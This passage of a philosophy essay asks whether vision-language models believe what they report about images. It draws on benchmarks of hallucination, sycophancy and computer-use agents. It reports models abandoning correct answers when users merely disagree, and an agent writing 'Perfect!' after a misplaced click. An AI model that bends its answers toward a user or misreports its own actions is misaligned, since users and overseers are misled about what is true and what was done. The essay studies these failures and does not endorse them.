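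The probes in *Mirage Probes* can be no better than the behavioural labels used to train them. Tests of use also depend on behaviour, because researchers must observe what the model says after changing its activations.

Interpretationists have a further reason to treat internal findings as secondary, because they hold that a state that never affects behaviour has no bearing on what a system believes. A probe's failure to find a belief also wouldn't count against it if attributing the belief predicted the model's answers well. Internal findings would still be useful for predicting what the model would do in untested situations.

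The representationalist can answer that behaviour is poor evidence in this case. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many theories of belief require no internal representation, but they say the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly with models. Betting is one example, since a model can't collect its winnings and money may not motivate it. But researchers can inspect a model's internal workings. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access to those workings may not be enough without knowing how the model behaves in different circumstances.

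On present evidence, both views favor "four" as the model's belief about the five-legged dog, if it believes either number. A model that keeps saying "four" behaves as if it believed the dog had four legs. Inside the model, the usual number, four, dominates in the late layers, where changes affect the answer most.

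## Behaviour after the report: how to read fluent but inaccurate descriptions

Suppose a photograph shows a desk with only a red mug on it. A user asks what is on the desk, and the model answers, "A red mug stands to the left of an open silver laptop." The sentence is fluent and specific, but there is no laptop, and the answer alone doesn't show why the model mentioned one. An interpreter without access to the model's activations can still learn more by asking further questions, contradicting the model, telling it that no image arrived, or giving it a task that depends on where the laptop is.

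### Five readings of one wrong answer

The model may have a false belief about the scene. Perhaps it mistook a shadow behind the mug for a laptop, as a person might at a glance. An invented detail can also express a false belief, as in Lederman and Mahowald's example of Lu's job at Harvard.

Alternatively, the model may have no belief about the desk and may have produced the sentence only because it was likely text. Descriptions of desks often mention laptops, and "an open silver laptop" is an ordinary way to continue such a description.

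The model may instead believe that photographs of desks usually show a laptop, and may have assumed that this one does without checking. People do the same when they try to remember what was on a colleague's desk.

If the upload failed, the model may also be going along with the user's assumption that there is a picture, without accepting it as true. An actor does something similar when drinking from an empty cup as if it held tea.

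Finally, the model may have beliefs in some subjects and not in others. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model whose descriptions of everyday pictures depend on the pictures may be less reliable with chest X-rays. This reading is compatible with the other four, since each could be right about some subjects.

The readings lead to different predictions about what the model will do next.

| Reading | Further questions | Contradiction | "No image arrived" | A task |
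|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the scene | The same laptop turns up in new conversations about the same picture | Keeps the claim if the user merely disagrees, but drops it after a close-up | Objects that it does have a picture | Goes to the spot where it took the laptop to be |
| No belief, only likely text | Answers agree with the earlier words, and stop agreeing without them | Gives whatever reply usually follows such a challenge | Apologises, but may describe the desk again later | The action may not match the description |
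| Belief about what such images usually show | Reports laptops on other desks too | Accepts that this desk is an exception | Withdraws the description, but still expects laptops on desks | Goes to the usual spot |
| Going along with the user | Answers follow whatever each question assumes | Adopts the user's view | Stops describing the desk | Does what the user seems to expect |
| Belief in some subjects only | Steady in some subjects, erratic in others | Gives way in some subjects only | Depends on the subject | Depends on the subject |

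If the upload had really failed, "No image arrived" would be true, and a model with ordinary beliefs should then withdraw its description.

### Follow-up questions about the same image

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, used one model to question others about photographs. The questioner had a list of the objects in each picture, with their attributes and relations. It invented a purpose for the user, such as finding the restroom in a restaurant, then asked ordinary questions, follow-ups, and questions about plausible objects that were not in the picture. Some questions presupposed something absent, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" for a picture with no man.

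Interviews contained more false claims than captions did. For the small open model InternVL3-8B, human annotators found a hallucination in 15.0 per cent of caption sentences and 26.6 per cent of interview sentences. Questions that assumed the presence of something not in the image led to the most false objects per answer. This fits the reading that models go along with the user, but it also fits the reading that they produce likely text, because a question about what a man is eating with is usually followed by the name of a utensil.

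Li and colleagues also tested the models with and without access to the earlier turns of the conversation. For each answer, they measured the share of mentioned objects that matched nothing in the picture's list. Without the earlier turns, this share stayed between 21 and 25 per cent after the opening questions. With those turns, the share began near 26 per cent, rose to between 30 and 32 in the first third of the conversation, and then stayed around 30. Models with the earlier turns tended to repeat and elaborate on their previous claims and mention fewer new details.

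So the models' own words caused some of the errors, but most of the error rate remained without them. The rates don't show whether the same false object came back each time. To test for a belief in the silver laptop, an interpreter would have to ask about the desk in several new conversations, without the original answer, and see whether the laptop reappeared to the right of the mug. She would also need to try pictures of other desks, because a general expectation about desks could produce a laptop every time too.

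Agreement within a single conversation is weaker evidence, since it is consistent with all five readings. The models also sometimes contradicted themselves. Wrong attributes made up 20 per cent of the errors the annotators marked, and many of these came in follow-up answers, where models changed an attribute they had first got right.

### Contradiction without new evidence

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested such changes with questions about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and stereotypes in photographs. They kept only the questions that a model at first answered correctly. The user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a flat statement, as a belief, with great confidence, with a claim to authority, or as something most people thought. This assertion came either in the original question or after the model had answered, in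 which case the model could use its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Switched to the wrong answer, pressure in the question | Switched to the wrong answer, pressure after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

A person who can see that a mug is red doesn't usually call it blue because someone else does. The high rates therefore count against the view that these models' correct answers expressed firm beliefs about the pictures. Grok 4.2 is a partial exception because it rarely changed its answers. It may have had a more settled view or been repeating its earlier text.

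The flat statement was the most effective kind of pressure. When it came after the model's answer, the models switched 51.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34.8 per cent when the user claimed authority. Someone weighing testimony would normally trust an expert more than an unexplained assertion. These models behaved more like a model that goes along with whatever the user treats as settled.

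The rates also depended on the subject. Islam and colleagues used judge models to check whether a model conceded to the user in its reasoning, even if its final answer didn't change. When the pressure came after the first answer, this happened in an average of 71.1 per cent of pathology cases, and in 95.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model had its lowest rate on the stereotype questions. We would expect this difference if models had beliefs about some kinds of picture and not others.

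However, many of the correct answers about pathology may have been luck. Before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94 of the 150 yes-or-no pathology questions correctly. A model that knew 38 of the answers and guessed the other 112 would, on average, get the same score, with 56 of its correct answers due to chance. Giving up a guess when someone disagrees is reasonable, so the high rate may show that the model had few beliefs about these images to begin with, rather than that it abandoned them.

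Islam and colleagues also tested cases in which a model had given way to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with its own earlier, correct reasoning, kept the user's assertion, and asked for a final answer. The models returned to the correct answer in 79.2 per cent of the mathematics cases but only 31.4 per cent of the pathology cases. A mathematical answer follows from the steps before it, so a model can recover it by continuing the text. In pathology, the models' earlier account of the image usually wasn't enough to restore the correct answer.

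All of these tests began with correct answers, whereas the mug report is wrong. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) measured changes in both directions, though for moral judgements about pictures rather than descriptions. After a user disagreed without giving new evidence, open models changed sides in 33.5 to 42.9 per cent of cases on average, and proprietary models in 7.3 to 16.4 per cent. Models changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Those that corrected more of their wrong judgements also abandoned more correct ones, so they seem to have been responding to the disagreement more than to who was right. If a model withdraws its claim about the laptop as soon as a user objects, an interpreter therefore can't assume that it checked the picture again.

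### Contradiction with evidence

A false belief about the scene should change in response to good evidence. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from the object in each of 118 photographs, such as the small horizontal wing at the tail of an aeroplane. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models classified the part as visible in 93 to 98 per cent of cases when shown the original photographs. When shown the edited ones, they correctly classified it as not visible in only 44 to 75 per cent of cases.

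The researchers then gave the models a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. When the report came after a model's first answer, they asked the model to answer again.

| Model | Right at first | Right after the detector's report | Net share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.3% | 73.7% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 76.3% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 82.2% | 28% |
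| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 64.4% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 48.3% | 8% |

Across all ten models, the average rose from 56.2 to 64.5 per cent, though some of that rise may have come simply from asking twice. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the models are "deep-down convinced" that the missing part is there. Persisting despite contrary evidence is more like conviction than like going along with a user.

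But a detector's failure to find something can be poor evidence that it is absent. Guo and colleagues also tested a real detector, OWLv2, which at its default setting missed the part in 53 per cent of the original photographs, where the part was present. The simulated detector never missed a part that was present, but a model that treated it like a real one would have good reason to keep a confident judgement.

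The wrong answers also differed in kind. In 16.1 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the missing part as clearly visible, and in 39.8 per cent as visible but hard to see. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the figures were 51.7 and 0.8 per cent. "Hard to see" is a natural answer for a model that expects an aeroplane to have a tail wing but finds little sign of one in the picture, so it fits the interpretation that the model has a belief about such images in general. "Clearly visible" fits a false belief about this particular image better, though a model could also produce it without any belief.

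In one case, a model used an image tool to crop the photograph, and the enlarged view plainly had no tail wing. The model said the wing had been "cropped out". People who are sure of something explain away evidence in a similar way, but a single example can't show how often models do it.

Telling a model that the image is missing removes the basis for its whole description. In the guessing comparison by Asadi and colleagues, telling GPT-5.1 beforehand that there was no image lowered its accuracy, so the information affected its answers. To test whether a model withdraws a description, an interpreter would have to give it this information afterwards. The interpreter could let the model describe the desk, tell it that the upload had failed, and ask several turns later how many things were on the desk. If the model apologised when told of the failure but later answered "two", the apology was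 only a suitable reply and the model had not withdrawn its description.

### Clicks on a screenshot

Computer-use agents operate a computer from screenshots, so they act on images as well as describe them. To press a Save button, an agent has to give coordinates, such as 378 pixels across and 693 down. The coordinates show where the agent took the button to be, and an experimenter can compare them with what the agent wrote.

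*AgentSynth* (2025) reports that agents often named the right button but clicked in the wrong place, then repeated the same wrong click. In an example from *SCUBA* (2025), a test of agents on business software, Claude Sonnet 4 misplaced a click and then wrote "Perfect!" That remark fitted the agent's record of past actions, which included the click, better than it fitted the screen. This is some evidence for the likely-text reading, although people also assume, without checking, that a button has worked.

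Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured such mismatches in phone-operating agents. At every step, an agent wrote its reasoning and then gave an action. Another model worked out which action the reasoning implied, which gives two measures:

execution gap = steps with correct reasoning but a wrong action / all steps

reasoning gap = steps with wrong reasoning but a correct action / all steps

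Suppose that over 100 steps the reasoning is correct 80 times, the action is correct 70 times, and both are correct 65 times. The execution gap, where only the reasoning is correct, is then 15 per cent, and the reasoning gap, where only the action is correct, is 5 per cent. In 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and dataset that Dong and colleagues tested, the reasoning was correct more often than the action. Both gaps were smaller in larger versions of one agent, UI-TARS, but the execution gap was still above 10 per cent in the 72-billion-parameter version.

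These figures cover typing and swiping as well as clicks. They may also overstate how accurate the reasoning was, because the model that interpreted it also had the screenshot and could sometimes have found the right button from a vague description. However, Dong and colleagues found that this model's judgments mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

A missed click doesn't show that the agent failed to identify the button, because pointing accurately is a separate skill. Where the click lands matters more. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts an error as a location error only if the agent's reasoning named the correct visible target. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates clicks that land just outside a button from clicks on something that isn't on the screen, including guesses based on where such things usually are. An agent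 that clicks a few pixels from the Save button has probably located it. If the button is at the bottom of the screen and the agent clicks the top left corner, where many programs put Save, it is acting on expectation.

Expectations and the wording of an instruction can also guide an action. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), an agent asked to insert a comment into a document took the usual route through the Review tab, although the screen already showed the comment button under Home. The usual route may also have worked, so the agent wasn't necessarily wrong about the screen. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model told to click the "First Name" textbox clicked the words "First Name" above the box. It had located the words on the screen but treated the label as the textbox.

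An interpreter could also use a click test to check the mug report, by asking the model to mark the laptop in the photograph. If the model marked the shadow behind the mug, and did so again in new conversations, a false belief about the scene would be the most natural explanation. Marks scattered over the bare desk would count against that explanation.

### How much each detail counts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Let E be something in a report. For the explanations that the input drove the report and that expectation drove it, the ratio is

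L = p(E | input) / p(E | expectation).

Multiplying the odds of the first explanation by L gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose a different photograph shows a laptop and a red mug with three handles, and the interpreter at first considers the two explanations equally likely. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the report | p if the input drove it | p if expectation drove it | L | New probability that the input drove it |
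|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a laptop" (correct and common) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% |
| "The mug has three handles" (correct and unusual) | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 99% |
| The sentences are fluent | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |
| "The mug has one handle" (wrong but usual) | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 17% |

Fluency is not evidence that a description came from the picture, because a model writes equally good sentences whether or not it did. Mentioning the laptop is weak evidence, and mentioning the mug's three handles is strong evidence because a model relying on expectation would almost never produce that detail. If the report gets the laptop right but gives the mug one handle, the two likelihood ratios multiply to about 0.48, and the probability that the report came from the picture falls to 32 per cent. A half-right description can therefore be slight evidence against its having come from the picture.

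Multiplying ratios is legitimate only if the details are independent once we know what caused the report. "There is a laptop" and "The laptop has a keyboard" are not independent, because a model that has written the first will write the second without further information from the image. An interpreter who treated ten such details as independent would get a ratio of about 5,700 from a single piece of evidence.

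The invented figure of 0.40 is plausible for a common detail. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, five models answered 4,751 questions about real images without seeing the images. For 2,190 of these questions, or 46 per cent, at least one model was right. Each model alone did worse, and some of the answers were lucky guesses, but correct answers without the image were not rare.

The same calculation applies to the detector. OWLv2 reported nothing in 84 per cent of the photographs with a missing part and 53 per cent of those with the part present, a ratio of 1.6. Its failure to find a tail wing is therefore even weaker evidence than a correct mention of the laptop in the invented example.

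A high ratio shows that the picture influenced the report, but not that the model believes the report. The comparison also includes only two explanations, the picture or expectation, when a single report can come from both. For example, "three handles" could come from the picture and "laptop" from expectation.

### People who deny that they are blind

People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, most often from a stroke, but they insist that they can see and may describe what is around them. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) reports the case of an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied that she had lost her sight and invented descriptions of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who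 said he could see but did not blink at threatening movements, could recognise objects only by touch, and wrongly described what his doctors showed him.

Doctors don't know why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* mentions the theory that damage to connecting fibres cuts some parts of the brain off from others, and describes the inventions as filling in for missing sensory input. Severe loss of sight alone doesn't cause the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after several strokes but did not deny his loss of sight. He developed the syndrome five years later, after another stroke.

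We still attribute beliefs to a patient with Anton syndrome, even though most of what she says about the things in front of her is wrong, partly because belief explains what she does. She is sure that she can see, so she crosses a room without feeling her way and bumps into the furniture. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* reports that patients may also make excuses for their mistakes or even put themselves in danger to prove that they can see.

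Her other beliefs are a further reason. Touch and hearing still keep many of her beliefs about the room correct, and she learned to use words such as "cup" during years of normal sight. Her false reports are therefore still about cups, as the feverish person's were about mice, and losing one sense late in life doesn't violate the correctness constraint.

These reasons are stronger evidence that the patient believes she can see than that she believes each thing she describes. If she mentions a cup on the table and reaches for it, she probably believes it is there. If she calls it a vase a minute later, she may have made up the cup in passing and had no settled belief about what was on the table.

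Only part of this applies to a model. A vision-language model that describes most ordinary photographs correctly has a record of successful reports, so when it describes an image it was not given, the error could be a local breakdown like the patient's. A text-only model, such as the one Asadi and colleagues trained to answer questions about chest X-rays, has no such record with images.

The argument from action is even weaker. Patients keep claiming they can see when doctors contradict them, and bear the consequences, whereas many of the models that Islam and colleagues tested gave up even correct answers because a user disagreed. A model's claim that the tail wing was "cropped out" resembles a patient's excuse, and an agent that keeps clicking where there is no button is the closest parallel to a patient walking into a table. But the agents' descriptions often don't match their clicks,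 while a patient's confident words and steps both suggest a belief that they can see.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, would object to relying on behaviour in either case. He quotes Chalmers's condition that an interpretation should help to predict a system's behaviour "in a wide range of cases", and argues that attributing beliefs on this basis goes too far. He thinks that saying a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat could explain its behaviour without describing what is really going on. The patient's case doesn't depend on interpretation alone, because she is a human being who had beliefs before her stroke, and nothing comparable is known about a model. The objection is a good reason not to infer full belief from successful prediction, but it has less force against Chalmers's quasi-beliefs. DeVita considers these hollow, but attributing them to a system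 doesn't involve any claim about an inner psychology.

Chalmers's condition is demanding enough to distinguish the two cases. A patient who wrongly says that there is a chair behind her is likely to try to sit on it. When a model says that there is a laptop beside the mug, an interpreter can predict its next few answers, but she can be much less sure what it will say after the user objects or where it will click.
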